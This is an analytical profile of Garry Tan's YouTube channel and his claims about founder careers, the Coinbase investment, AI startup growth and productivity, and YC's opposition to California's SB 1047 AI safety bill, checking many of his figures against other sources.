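# Garry Tan's YouTube channel and his commentary on AI startups, regulation and San Francisco

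## The channel, its advice to founders and its audience

Garry Tan is a Canadian-American investor who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC). On his personal YouTube channel, @garrytan, he gives advice to people who want to start technology companies. He studied computer systems engineering at Stanford and worked at Microsoft, then became the tenth employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. According to his official YC profile, he also designed Palantir's logo. In 2008 he co-founded Posterous, a service for publishing a blog by email. Fortune (2016) reported that Posterous raised more than $10 million and that Twitter bought it in 2012 and shut it down a year later. Tan was a partner at YC from 2011 to 2015, co-founded the venture capital firm Initialized Capital, and returned to YC as president and chief executive in January 2023.

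### How YC earns its money

An accelerator funds groups of very young companies and coaches them for a few months in return for a share of each. YC calls each group a batch and works with it for about twelve weeks, ending with a "Demo Day" when the founders pitch to outside investors. It invests $500,000 in every startup, according to the channel description reproduced by the YouTube statistics service vidIQ, and takes a stake of roughly 7 to 10%. YC usually makes no money from that stake until another company buys the startup or the startup goes public.

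If YC holds 7% of a company and later investors' new shares don't shrink that stake, a $10 million sale brings YC $700,000, little more than it put in. A $1 billion sale brings it $70 million, 140 times its money. A few very large successes therefore cover the rest of its investments. In a post that Y Combinator shows on his profile, Tan estimated that 4.5% of the startups in its programme since 2010 have become billion-dollar companies, and that these account for two-thirds of the total value.

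YC also used to make larger, later investments through a fund called Continuity, which Tan closed. In *Garry Tan*, an autumn 2025 interview with the podcaster Andrew Warner, he explained that other investors could read it as a bad sign if YC's own fund passed on a startup's next round, and that the fund put YC in competition with the firms it wanted as partners. YC now has fifteen investing partners, and each startup keeps one of them as its adviser for the life of the company.

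### Why he started making videos

Tan began posting around 2019, while he was managing partner of Initialized. He explained why in The Hustle's *Garry Tan tells us why he’s creating YouTube content*, an interview from early 2021. Early venture capital, he said, "used to be a priesthood", open to people with the right school and friends. Investors' blogs had let him in, and he wanted to do the same for others. He chose video, although it takes more work than writing, because he thought it was "way higher bandwidth" and could offer about fifteen minutes a week of "the real deal". He had also seen younger colleagues greet the YouTube star Casey Neistat as if they had known him for years, and he wanted that kind of connection. He kept his Instagram messages open, got hundreds a week, and took recurring questions as a sign that he should make a video about them.

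Tan's other motive was to offer an alternative to negative press coverage of technology. He told The Hustle that not every journalist was negative about technology, but that there had to be another narrative, "a tech optimistic view". Techno-optimism is the belief that faster technical progress is the main source of human welfare and that governments should rarely slow it. On the channel, Tan mostly expresses it as encouragement, telling viewers that anyone with skill and drive can build something and that investors will fund it. In the interview, he tied that promise to "a world of zero interest rates" in which money was easy to find. After the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, many kinds of startup found it harder to raise money.

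Tan wrote in the descriptions of his early videos that he had no staff or crew and was going for "raw and unfiltered, not perfect". He made one video in about three hours one night, on the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues rejected his case for handwashing. Others covered email overload, Carl Jung's idea of the shadow, and decentralised finance. He aimed for one video a week and posted transcripts on his blog. The advertising revenue went to Code2040, a nonprofit that supports Black and Latino people in technology. The channel also promoted Tan's firm, Initialized, which hoped to fund companies run by founders who liked the videos. The video descriptions listed the firm's best investments and the assets it managed.

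### Salaries and ownership

By YC's count, five of the channel's videos have more than 300,000 views each. Three of them make versions of the argument that employers keep most of the value skilled people create, so skilled people should own a piece of the business.

In *My $200 million startup mistake*, Tan describes turning down an early job at Palantir. Soon after he graduated in 2003, friends who were starting the company flew him to a dinner with Thiel. Thiel asked what Microsoft paid him, wrote a cheque for a year's salary, $72,000, and told him to cash it and quit. Tan refused because he might be promoted to "level sixty" the next year. He joined later on worse terms, and he estimates that the decision cost him $200 million or more, $200 million being 1% of the $20 billion at which he values Palantir in the video. He concludes that only equity, meaning shares in the company, gives employees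 access to the value they create. Google, he says, makes $1.6 million a year in pure profit per employee, and its engineers and designers create perhaps ten or a hundred times that. In *Learn or Earn*, a talk at Stanford, Tan (2023) made the same point about Microsoft, which he said earned about $650,000 in profit per employee while it paid him $74,000.

The Google figure cannot be right, because a company's profit cannot exceed its revenue. In another video, Tan divides Google's revenue of $166 billion by its roughly 135,000 employees and gets about $1.2 million each. He may have mistaken revenue for profit. Even a correct average would not show what one engineer adds, since Google's earnings also depend on its data centres, brand and hold on search, which remain when the engineer leaves. The story is also unusual because Thiel's cheque covered a year of lost pay, which made the choice nearly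 riskless, and very few viewers will ever get such an offer.

Ochtarcus' *LEARN, EARN or QUIT*, a transcript of the video of that name, gives Tan's rule for judging a job. A job should teach you something or pay you well, ideally both, and if it does neither you should leave. Tan puts learning first. He says a beginner should become either a "maker", who designs and builds, or a "hustler", who sells and manages, and should prove it with work that people can see. He suggests finding customers for a startup without asking first, then sending them to its founder. He says some of the best founders he has met began with gradebook software for their own teachers. He thinks earning first is dangerous because people get used to spending, and he plays a clip of the philosopher Alan Watts describing yacht owners in Sausalito who never learned to sail and use their boats for cocktail parties.

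This is sensible advice, and The Engineering Manager, a blog on running software teams, repeats it for readers considering a job change. Tan's arithmetic about equity is weaker. He says that a founder may still own 10 to 30% of the company when it is sold, and that an early employee may have between 0.25% and 2%. If the company sold for $100 million, which most startups never reach, an employee with 0.25% would get $250,000 before tax, possibly for several years' work. Tan says in the same video that Google and Facebook pay engineers hundreds of thousands of dollars. His own experience at a startup was more typical. As a student he spent a summer at a software company that did not close one sale while he was there, and he learned and earned little.

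Tan also plays a clip of Bill Gates discussing the idea that ten thousand hours of practice make an expert. Gates says that 90% of people drop out after about fifty hours, and 90% of the rest after another fifty, so anyone who reaches ten thousand has "chosen and been chosen" many times. Tan calls this "absolutely right" and then goes back to recommending the ten thousand hours, even though Gates had just said that most people drop out long before then.

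The most watched of the five, with 802,000 views, is "Stop chasing money -- Chase wealth". According to BriefRead's *STOP Chasing Money -- Chase WEALTH*, an automatic summary of the video, Tan defines wealth as access to goods and services and money as a tool for moving it around. A person has only so many hours to sell, but someone who owns a product can earn while asleep and reinvest the profit in the business to attract better staff and more customers. This requires skills that are both rare and in demand, and Tan's example is the basketball player Dennis Rodman, who became exceptional at rebounding. Much of this advice is older than the channel. The Marginalian's *How to Get Rich* (2014) traces the distinction between money and wealth to a 1970 essay by Watts and to "How to Make Wealth", an essay by YC's co-founder Paul Graham in his 2004 book *Hackers & Painters*. The advice holds up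 well for one person, but it cannot work for everyone who watches, because a skill that all of them acquire is no longer rare, and a company needs people who sell it their hours.

Tan has an answer to the criticism that he reasons from winners. He conceded to The Hustle that an investor can make many investments and needs only one or two to succeed, while for an individual "it's a much tougher decision", but he said that a founder who fails in technology still has many opportunities. He told Warner that founding a company moves a career ahead by five or ten years even without a big success. If that is true, the odds of a billion-dollar outcome matter much less. His evidence is a handful of people he knows whose startups found a buyer, such as the founders of BackType, who were in his YC batch and sold to Twitter, where their team created the company's advertising business. Testing the claim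 would require following founders whose companies closed with nothing and comparing them with similar engineers who kept their jobs.

### The Coinbase bet

"How I turned $300k into $2 billion" describes the best investment of Tan's life. Initialized Capital's *I funded Coinbase in 2012* (2021) gives the same account in writing. In March 2012 Brian Armstrong, then an engineer at Airbnb, sent Tan 0.05 bitcoin, worth about 23 cents, through a prototype of what became Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange. Tan gave the application the highest vote in YC's system, which guaranteed Armstrong an interview, and later invested. He says he was ready for the idea because he had tried to buy bitcoin on an early exchange, Mt. Gox, and found it terrible to use, and because a book he had read while working for Thiel's hedge fund had made him doubt that government-issued currencies would last. He also trusted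 Armstrong as a builder with experience fighting fraud. He advises viewers to be "contrarian and right", to build things themselves, and to write a compelling email.

The amount in the title does not survive a check. Tan says the shares he bought for $300,000 are worth more than $2.4 billion, at a time when investors valued Coinbase at about $100 billion. Coinbase went public in April 2021, and Forbes worked out what the firm held. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported the sums:

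| | Money invested | Share of Coinbase | Value after first day of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investments, 2012–13 | $300,000 | 0.66% | about $565 million |
| With later purchases, 2015 and 2018 | $1.3 million | 0.8% | about $680 million |

Tan's claim of $2.4 billion is best compared with $565 million, since the better-known $680 million includes shares that cost another million dollars. The market valued Coinbase at $85.7 billion that day, below Tan's $100 billion, but this explains little of the gap. A 0.66% stake would be worth $660 million at Tan's valuation, and Coinbase would have to be worth about $364 billion for the stake to reach $2.4 billion. Newcomer's *The Golden Ticket*, published on the day of the listing, put Tan's stake in the "high nine digits", which agrees with Forbes and not with the video. Initialized's headline, "6000x", does not match its own text either,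 because $2.4 billion is 8,000 times $300,000. On Forbes's figures, the first investments returned about 1,900 times the money, which still makes them one of the great early bets in venture capital. The "I" in the video's title is also inaccurate, because Newcomer reported that Tan and his partners had run out of personal money to invest and had raised the fund from outsiders, who were entitled to their part of the gain.

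It is also hard to see how a viewer could use "contrarian and right" as a rule, because nobody knows which contrarian ideas are right until later. Harj Taggar, then Tan's colleague at YC and at Initialized, told Newcomer that Coinbase's application had "a lot of red flags" and that Graham had given it a very small chance of becoming gigantic. Writers at the technology news site TechCrunch left Coinbase off their list of ten favourites from that batch. Tan had more conviction than most and deserves credit for it, but he invested $50,000 on Demo Day and later wished he had invested more. At the end of the video, he says he was "incredibly lucky".

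### Where ideas come from

Tan (2020), in *Billion dollar startup ideas*, discusses how founders can decide what to build. He says people copy one another's desires, so they start the same photo-sharing, podcasting and travel apps and compete away each other's profits. He advises founders to have experiences that others lack and to notice the problems those experiences reveal. His two main examples, in Ochtarcus' transcript of the video, are Ryan Petersen and Jack Conte. Petersen imported motorbikes from China, lived there for two years running the supply chain, and then started the freight company Flexport. Conte put his band's music on YouTube, found that musicians with large audiences could not make a living from them, and co-founded Patreon, through which fans pay creators. Tan adds that good ideas often look like toys at first, as when Western Union passed on the telephone because early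 models carried a voice only a mile or two.

Tan refers viewers to *How to Get Startup Ideas* (Graham, 2012), which advises founders to look for problems, preferably their own, instead of trying to think of startup ideas. Graham argues that founders who have a problem themselves at least know it exists, and that the most common mistake startups make is solving problems no one has.

Tan knew these cases firsthand, since he invested early in Flexport and met Patreon's founders when they were just getting started. For the same reason, they are a poor sample. Plenty of people have imported motorbikes or played in bands, and Tan doesn't say in the video how many of them started companies that failed. One viewer objected in the comments that good ideas are common, while people with the knowledge or money to build a prototype are scarce. Tan partly agrees, since he closes by telling viewers to keep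 working on their skills. He also calls his examples "bread crumbs" and warns against copying them.

### Writing scripts with AI

By 2025 Tan was writing his videos with the help of AI models. He described the method to Warner in enough detail for others to copy it:

1. He gave the scripts of his most successful videos to Google's Gemini 2.5, which could take in a lot of text at once, and asked for the features they had in common. The list included a fast hook, attention to the founder's psychology, and a rhythm of claim, brisk explanation, vivid example and takeaway.
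2. He turned the list into a prompt, a standing instruction to write a script in that format from whatever ideas he supplied.
3. For each new video he adds rough notes: a conversation with a founder about whether to change direction, say, or a post from X or a clip he wants to use. The model drafts a script in three acts.
4. He edits the draft in ChatGPT's canvas, a window in which user and model work on the same text, and gives instructions as he would to a junior writer.
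5. When he likes the result, he asks the model to improve the prompt in the light of the session. He numbers the new version and uses it next time.

He said he had repeated this loop 20 or 30 times. The first drafts were bad. Later versions of the prompt included what he called a "grab bag of tricks", such as opening with 15 to 45 seconds of film or television that mirrors the theme, or quoting an authority like Graham, Watts or the investor Naval Ravikant. He can now write a ten-minute script on his phone during a commute, when it previously took him two or three hours. He does not think the model could do it alone, and said that without the writer's own voice "it's slop".

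The time saving is plausible, and Tan can easily judge it. It is harder to know whether the scripts are better, because he gave the model only his hits. The features they share may be just as common in his less-watched videos, in which case they don't explain why the hits succeeded. He could have checked by also giving the model his failures and asking what differed. The loop also tends to make new videos resemble the old ones, since features such as the Watts clip in "LEARN, EARN or QUIT" are now in effect part of the formula.

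### How many people watch

The channel had about 60,000 subscribers when The Hustle interviewed Tan in early 2021. A later interview with The Information, which appears from its contents to date from 2022, put the figure at 212,000. In that interview, Tan recalled that Jimmy Donaldson, the YouTuber known as MrBeast, had told him on the audio app Clubhouse "early last year" that his "thumbnails and titles were garbage". Tan said he had about 5,000 subscribers at the time and made some changes afterwards. That number is hard to reconcile with The Hustle's 60,000 from about the same months. The Hustle's figure is more reliable because it was published at the time, while Tan was speaking from memory. The conversation may have taken place earlier than he remembered, so the story is not a reliable measure of how much better thumbnails can help a channel.

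Growth then slowed. In *Who is Garry Tan?*, a profile for the influencer-marketing firm Favikon, Sarthak Ahuja (2024) counted 268,000 subscribers in November 2024, with an average of 20,800 views per video. Tan was posting 1.1 videos a month, though he had once promised one a week. The average view count is about 8% of the subscriber count (20,800 ÷ 268,000 = 0.078), which suggests that most subscribers skip a typical video, although the views also include people who do not subscribe. The five popular videos average about 443,000 views, more than twenty times as many, though they have had years to accumulate them. Much of the channel's reach evidently comes from this older career advice. Tan was still writing new scripts in autumn 2025, and the topic he mentioned to Warner, whether a founder should pivot, was a familiar one.

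YC's channel is separate from Tan's and much larger. According to vidIQ, it had 2.02 million subscribers, 750 videos and 87.6 million views on 6 October 2025, or roughly 117,000 views per video. It gained about 42,600 views that day, twice what an average video on Tan's own channel drew. The two channels are easy to confuse because YC's website lists his videos among its own, under the label "Garry's Channel", and because he often appears on Lightcone, a podcast on YC's channel. His comments on AI have drawn their largest video audience on YC's channel. Y Combinator lists a Lightcone episode on AI agents for particular trades at 1 million views, more than any video on his own channel. Tan also reaches more people in writing than through his own videos. Ahuja counted 482,900 followers for him on X, where Tan posted about 32 times a week and where much of his political commentary appears.

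## Tan's case for AI startups and how well it holds up

Tan believes there has never been a better time to start a software company. He argues that AI has made customers impatient to buy, that a few people can now build what once took a large staff, and that a product made for one trade can beat a general chatbot. He makes this case mostly on YC's channel and in interviews, and he set out much of it for Warner in autumn 2025.

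### Casetext and the heating contractors

Tan's main example is Casetext, a legal research company. He advised its founder, Jake Heller, at YC in about 2013. For roughly ten years Casetext indexed court rulings and legislation and found its users through search engines. Tan thinks a business like that could earn tens of millions of dollars a year at most. Heller got early access to OpenAI's language models through YC, but the first ones made things up, and a lawyer can lose a job over one such mistake.

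GPT-4, which came out in 2023, was good enough as long as Heller kept each question small. It could not reliably say whether a defendant was guilty, but it could help to build a timeline of events from thousands of pages. Tan describes the method in three steps:

1. Heller worked out how a lawyer does the job, which is to skim the documents piece by piece and mark what matters.
2. He gave the model one sentence or paragraph at a time and asked it to score whether the passage belonged in the timeline.
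3. He wrote tests, with sample inputs and the outputs he expected, to find out how reliably the model did each step.

A law firm would otherwise pay an analyst or junior lawyer thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for such a timeline. In a demo using the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, Casetext's product found ironic jokes the chief executive had made about the fraud. Tan says lawyers who saw this wanted to buy the product at once. He thinks a good AI demo now makes customers ask when they can start, whereas better software used to be a "nice to have".

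Casetext shows that the method can work in a profession that punishes errors. Its example is less useful to new founders, because Heller already had users, a decade of legal data and early access to the models. Thomson Reuters bought the company for $650 million in 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, so nobody knows whether Casetext could have earned the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars a year that Tan thinks had become possible.

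His other example is heating and air-conditioning contractors. He told Warner that they spend about $1 of every $100 of revenue on software such as ServiceTitan, which helps them run their business, and $5 or $6 on people who answer the phone and schedule visits. Avoca, a YC company, sells them AI that handles customer calls. If a startup can take over that work, it can compete for the wage budget as well as the software budget. The popular Lightcone episode "Vertical AI Agents Could Be 10X Bigger Than SaaS" applies the idea to many trades. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent by subscription, and a vertical agent is AI that does a whole job for one trade.

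Tan's own figures support five or six times, not ten, and even that is an upper limit, because a contractor has little reason to replace the receptionist unless the AI costs less. At half the price of the staff, AI would bring in $2.50 to $3 of every $100, and competition among startups would push the price down further. That would still be more than contractors now spend on software, so Tan's argument holds, but with a smaller multiple.

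### The growth figures

YC startups used to increase their revenue by about 2 to 4% a week during the twelve-week batch, Tan told Warner, and only one or two would manage 10%. By autumn 2025 the average had been at least 10% for more than a year, and some batches had grown by 15 or 20% a week. Compounding makes these differences larger than they look:

| Weekly growth | Revenue after 12 weeks | Revenue after 52 weeks, if growth continues |
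|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.27 times the start | 2.8 times |
| 4% | 1.6 times | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 142 times |
| 20% | 8.9 times | about 13,000 times |

Over a single batch, growth of 10% a week is less dramatic than it sounds. A startup that begins with $1,000 in monthly revenue ends with $3,100, and one new customer can account for the increase. The large gains appear in the year-long column, and few companies can grow that fast for a year.

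Tan also said that YC companies with 10 or 20 people "routinely" reach $10 million or $20 million a year in revenue within 10 to 20 months. The two claims are consistent only if the early growth continues well after Demo Day. A startup with $10,000 in monthly revenue that grew by 10% a week for ten months would reach about $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year. Tan did not say what share of YC's companies do this, so "routinely" could mean a large part of each batch or a few dozen startups.

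Tan has since named some of these companies. At YC's Startup School in 2026, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, he said that Emergent, from the summer 2024 batch, had reached more than $100 million of revenue within eight months of its public launch. It had 15 people when it passed $15 million in annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Retell AI, from the winter 2024 batch, reached $60 million with about 40 people. Some companies outside YC have grown in a similar way. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company and an investor in StackBlitz, reports that StackBlitz's product Bolt.new reached $30 million in annualised revenue in less than three months, with nearly $2 million per employee.

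Tan claimed at Startup School that such revenue per person "did not exist before", in software or any other industry. But in an earlier video, he calculated that Google takes in about $1.2 million per employee, which is more than Emergent did at that point. It is new, however, for companies a year or two old to match Google on this measure.

### One person as 400

Tan started programming again in January 2026, after stopping in 2013, and soon published two free tools. In an interview published that May, he told the record producer Rick Rubin that the turning point was Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic had released in November 2025.

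The first, gstack, is a set of written instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each instruction gives the model a role. The chief executive role is for working out what a version of the product ten times better would look like, and the engineering manager role is for checking that automatic tests cover most of the code. Tan said in *Stanford CS153 Frontier Systems* (2026), a lecture with the YC partner Diana Hu, that he used the engineering manager role about 20 times a day. He based another role, which imitates YC's partners questioning founders, on thousands of recorded conversations. He weakened it by 90% before releasing it, because people using the full version tended to get the answer that they should definitely join YC.

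His other tool, GBrain, gives an agent a memory. It collects the user's emails, calendar and notes, links them by person and subject, and finds the pages the agent needs for a task. By the time of the Startup School talk, Tan's own collection had 220,000 pages. In *Every company should have a Brain* (2026), he recommended the same for whole companies, so that one person could do the work of a thousand.

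In August 2026 Tan discussed these tools with Anish Acharya, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Chinese outlet Z Potentials published a long transcript, *喝点VC｜YC总裁Garry Tan* (2026). Tan told Acharya that a text file is an employee. He was referring to a "skill", a page of plain instructions for a recurring task, such as transcribing a meeting, listing who promised what, and flagging anything that contradicts earlier notes. The first attempt is often bad and expensive. The user corrects the agent, has it write the corrections into the file, and then schedules the task to run automatically. Tan said that companies of two or three people had used hundreds of such agents or files to go from nothing to $15 million in annual recurring revenue in about four months.

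The approach is similar to Heller's. In the Stanford lecture, Tan explained that a language model can work out the seating for a dinner of eight but hallucinates when the dinner is for 800. The solution is to leave judgement to the model and put counting and record-keeping into ordinary code. He says that when his own agents broke, it was nearly always because he had given the model work that belonged in code, or the reverse.

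In the spring Tan said he had rebuilt his old startup on a $200-a-month Claude Code plan. By November he was spending $100,000 to $200,000 a year on AI agents, according to *YC掌门人每年花至少70万元用AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a TechCrunch report on his appearance on Walter Isaacson's podcast. That is roughly 40 to 80 times the plan's annual price, and 20 to 40% of the $500,000 that YC invests in a startup. Tan called this too expensive for most people, but he considers it reasonable for a chief executive, who in his view gets to work the way others will in 2028.

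Tan expects the rest of the economy to change more slowly. He told Acharya that governments and large companies have their own inertia and that a full transformation may take 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with his account of customers who cannot wait, unless the rush is mostly among small businesses and a few professions. If he is right about large companies, founders who sell to them should plan for years of slow sales.

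### Will the revenue last?

Fast growth is worth little if customers leave after a few months. Suppose ten firms each pay $5,000 for a one-month trial. The startup can report $600,000 in annualised revenue, although none has agreed to pay for a second month. Batch figures are especially prone to this problem because founders are about to pitch to investors and want to show the fastest growth they can. Tan told Warner that Rosebud, an AI diary, retains its users well, but he gave no retention rate for it or for any batch.

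In *Y Combinator CEO Garry Tan* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Shane Parrish, Tan listed retention among the fundamentals that founders neglect when they chase fame and funding. Asked whether YC's larger cheques had improved its results, he said, "we find out in 10 years". About half of YC's companies eventually raise a Series A, the first large round of venture capital, and a quarter of those take five years or more to do so. On that timescale, the companies in his growth figures are much too young to judge.

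AI may also make customers easier to lose. The a16z Show's *Anish Acharya* (2026) summarises Acharya's view that coding agents will sharply reduce the cost of switching software suppliers. This helps a startup win a contractor from ServiceTitan, but also helps the next startup take that contractor away. Tan accepts much of this. He told Acharya that subscription software is now only a way into a market, and that a company needs something harder to copy, such as its own data or a network of users. In April 2026 he told the technology talk show TBPN that agency, taste and trust protect a startup, and that trust matters most once customers have built a product into their daily work. Trust is the most convincing of these protections, but it takes years to earn, and a company with ten months of sales has had little time to earn it.

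Tan has a financial interest in promoting AI startups, because YC gains when investors pay more for its companies and when more talented people apply. He told Rubin that the median startup now raises about $2.2 million around Demo Day, twice as much as when he took over. His financial interest is a good reason to want independent figures, but it doesn't make his figures wrong. He sees the accounts of hundreds of startups a year, which few other people can, and YC loses money if he misjudges which ones will last. The bigger risk is that he can choose which companies to mention. YC could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how many of the winter 2025 batch's customers were still paying a year after Demo Day.

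### Will the AI labs take over these markets?

Warner raised the obvious objection that OpenAI or Google could build the same products. Tan answered that startups adapt the labs' models to specific, unglamorous jobs, and that nobody can just take ChatGPT and have it run a contractor's phone line "yet", though he said this was entirely conceivable eventually. Warner then said the founder of Read AI expects one general notetaker to adapt itself to salespeople and everyone else. Tan said it might be too early to tell.

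Tan said that "all bets are off" if AI far exceeds human abilities. He called his position a reverse Pascal's wager, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that it is safer to bet on God's existence. He thinks superhuman AI would reorganise society so completely that no business plan could prepare for it, and that founders may as well plan for the world in which markets carry on. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but even without superintelligence, an ordinary OpenAI product that answers phones well and costs less would be enough to threaten Avoca.

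Other investors take that threat seriously. Martin Casado, also of a16z, said on The a16z Show that the leading labs "may consume the entire application layer" if they can raise three times as much as all the companies built on their models combined. The application layer is the products that customers use, which run on the labs' models. Tan replies that the labs benefit from startups, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come to see the companies that pay for its models as a sales force. OpenAI also learns from those payments which products sell.

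AI startups may also have to compete with customers who use the new tools Tan praises to build their own software. He told Warner that contractors might soon use AI to make their own apps, and he told the Stanford students that they could already connect an agent to a phone service and have it book things for them. A contractor with some technical help might therefore not need Avoca. Most contractors would probably still pay a company to keep the system running and take responsibility when it fails, but they would not pay $5 of every $100 for it.

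### Are the productivity gains real?

Tan has given very different figures for how much AI multiplies a person's work:

| When | Tan's claim | Where |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | He is 90 times as productive as in 2013 and writes 36,000 lines of code a day | TBPN |
| April 2026 | One person can do the work of 500 to 1,000 | Stanford lecture |
| May 2026 | He is about to do 100 times the programming he did in all of 2013 | Rubin |
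| August 2026 | Anyone can equal 400 of their selves from nine months earlier | Z Potentials |
| Startup School 2026 | He produces 400 times as much as in 2013, and at least 8 times after every discount | The AI Corner |

Tan's figures for lines of code are also inconsistent. He said at Startup School that he wrote about 14 useful lines a day in 2013, so 400 times as much would be 5,600. In *gstack*, his published description of the tool, he reports more than 600,000 lines in 60 days, or more than 10,000 a day. The 36,000 lines he gave TBPN would be about 2,600 times his 2013 rate, not 90 times. He may have been using different measures or counting his best days. The August version is the hardest to defend because he was not programming at all nine months earlier.

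The Stanford figure may come from Posterous, Tan's old startup. He says he rebuilt in five days what had taken ten people two years, or about 5,000 person-days, which is a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But he already knew what to build, and a copy with few users doesn't need the work that heavy traffic requires. Posterous had become one of the largest sites of its kind on Heroku, its hosting service, and Heroku's founders worried that the code would not handle the traffic.

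Programmers have long distrusted lines of code as a measure of productivity. In *Your code is worthless*, Fishel responds to Tan with the story of Bill Atkinson, an Apple engineer who replaced a clumsy program with a shorter, faster one in 1982 and reported his week's output as minus 2,000 lines. A developer who inspected Tan's code found bloat and beginners' mistakes, according to a Fast Company article that appears on QOSHE as *Y Combinator's CEO says he ships 37,000 lines of AI code per day* (2026). But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code* that line counts can sometimes indicate productivity with agents, because there used to be a hard limit on how much one engineer could write.

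Tan conceded to the Stanford students that the line count "might be a garbage metric" and apologised to people who had taken his trolling seriously. He said the real test is whether the software works and customers pay for it. In a further concession, he reduced the apparent gain from 400 times to a floor of 8 times by assuming that half his output is padding, that agents write bloated code, and that he is flattering himself. He therefore accepts that up to 98% of the apparent gain could be an illusion.

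gstack has clearly found users. Tan counted 30,000 a day at the start of April and about 15,000 in the Stanford lecture later that month. One of them, in Little Might's *The Garry Tan Stack* (2026), says that its security check found three real weaknesses in his code in 20 minutes. That is useful, but it doesn't tell us how much faster gstack makes anyone.

Controlled measurements have produced much smaller numbers. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools have improved enormously. METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up, but many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid part of the gain. The developers' mistake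 about their own speed still matters because Tan's estimates are also self-assessments.

Even Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, claims smaller productivity gains than Tan does. Its *The Claude Code guide for startups* advertises two to three times the engineering productivity. Traces' *Creator of Claude Code*, a set of notes on a Lightcone episode in which Tan took part, reports that Anthropic's engineers each produce two and a half times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program) as they did before the company introduced Claude Code. Tan had told Warner that each engineer on the Claude Code team does the work of 20 people, because Claude writes 95% of the team's code. This doesn't follow, because Claude could write 95% of the code without the team finishing any more work than before.

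More code may not mean a better product, either. In *claude code is not making your product better*, Ding accepts that agents speed up some programming but argues that products should then improve faster for each engineer. Ding cites three software builders who doubt that this is happening, none of them critics of AI. Tan might reply that founders working alone on a new idea gain the most, because established teams spend much of their time on meetings and old code, and he would probably be right about who gains the most. But he admitted at Startup School that he could not prove AI-written code had caused the growth of the winter 2025 batch, in which a quarter of the companies had code that was 95% AI-generated. His business case needs much less than a 400-fold gain. With the two- to threefold gain that Anthropic reports, a startup of ten people could do the work of 20 or 30 and save several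 million dollars a year in salaries.

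## AI regulation and the fight over SB 1047

Tan wants small companies to be free to build with AI, and he judges AI laws largely by whether they restrict that freedom. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district includes YC, wrote the bill. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, and YC publicly opposed it in June, when it was before the State Assembly.

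### What the bill required

The bill applied to developers of "covered models". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version, defines these as models that took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million to train. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. A company also became responsible if it fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

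The aim was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from an AI model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime for a person. A developer had three sets of duties:

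1. Before training, it had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan that named specific tests.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
3. After release, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

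The state's attorney general could sue if harm had occurred or was imminent. The penalty could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

### YC's letter

Politico reported in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) that more than 140 AI startup founders signed YC's letter against the bill. YC argued that the people who misuse a model should be responsible for that misuse, because its developer cannot foresee every use. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, makes the same case more fully in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He would therefore regulate particular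 applications rather than the underlying technology.

The comparison to a motor works for most uses of AI but fits SB 1047 less well, because the bill required developers to take care to prevent only a short list of catastrophes. A model that could teach a novice to make a biological weapon would be more like a stock of dangerous germs than a motor, and governments already restrict who may keep such germs. Punishing the attacker afterwards would also do little for thousands of victims.

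Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, added that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary liability law. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) replied that contracts between software companies and their users often block such claims for purely financial losses. But victims of a biological attack would have suffered more than financial losses, and few would have a contract with the developer.

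ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists four other complaints from YC. YC argued that the computing threshold was arbitrary, because nobody knew what size of model would be dangerous, and that the wording was so vague it would be "fodder for judges". It also said that the shutdown rule could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" and that companies would have a reason to leave California. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes YC's request for "a more balanced approach". But Wiener said YC had never sent him a detailed proposal, although he had contacted it in 2023, before introducing the bill.

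The complaint about the threshold had some merit. The committee accepted that models above 10^26 operations might prove harmless and that smaller ones might become dangerous. Its solution was to let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, change the threshold starting in 2027. The complaint about vagueness was partly right. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the bill explained only that this did not mean certainty. But YC's claim that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software" is implausible for a law limited to models that cost $100 million.

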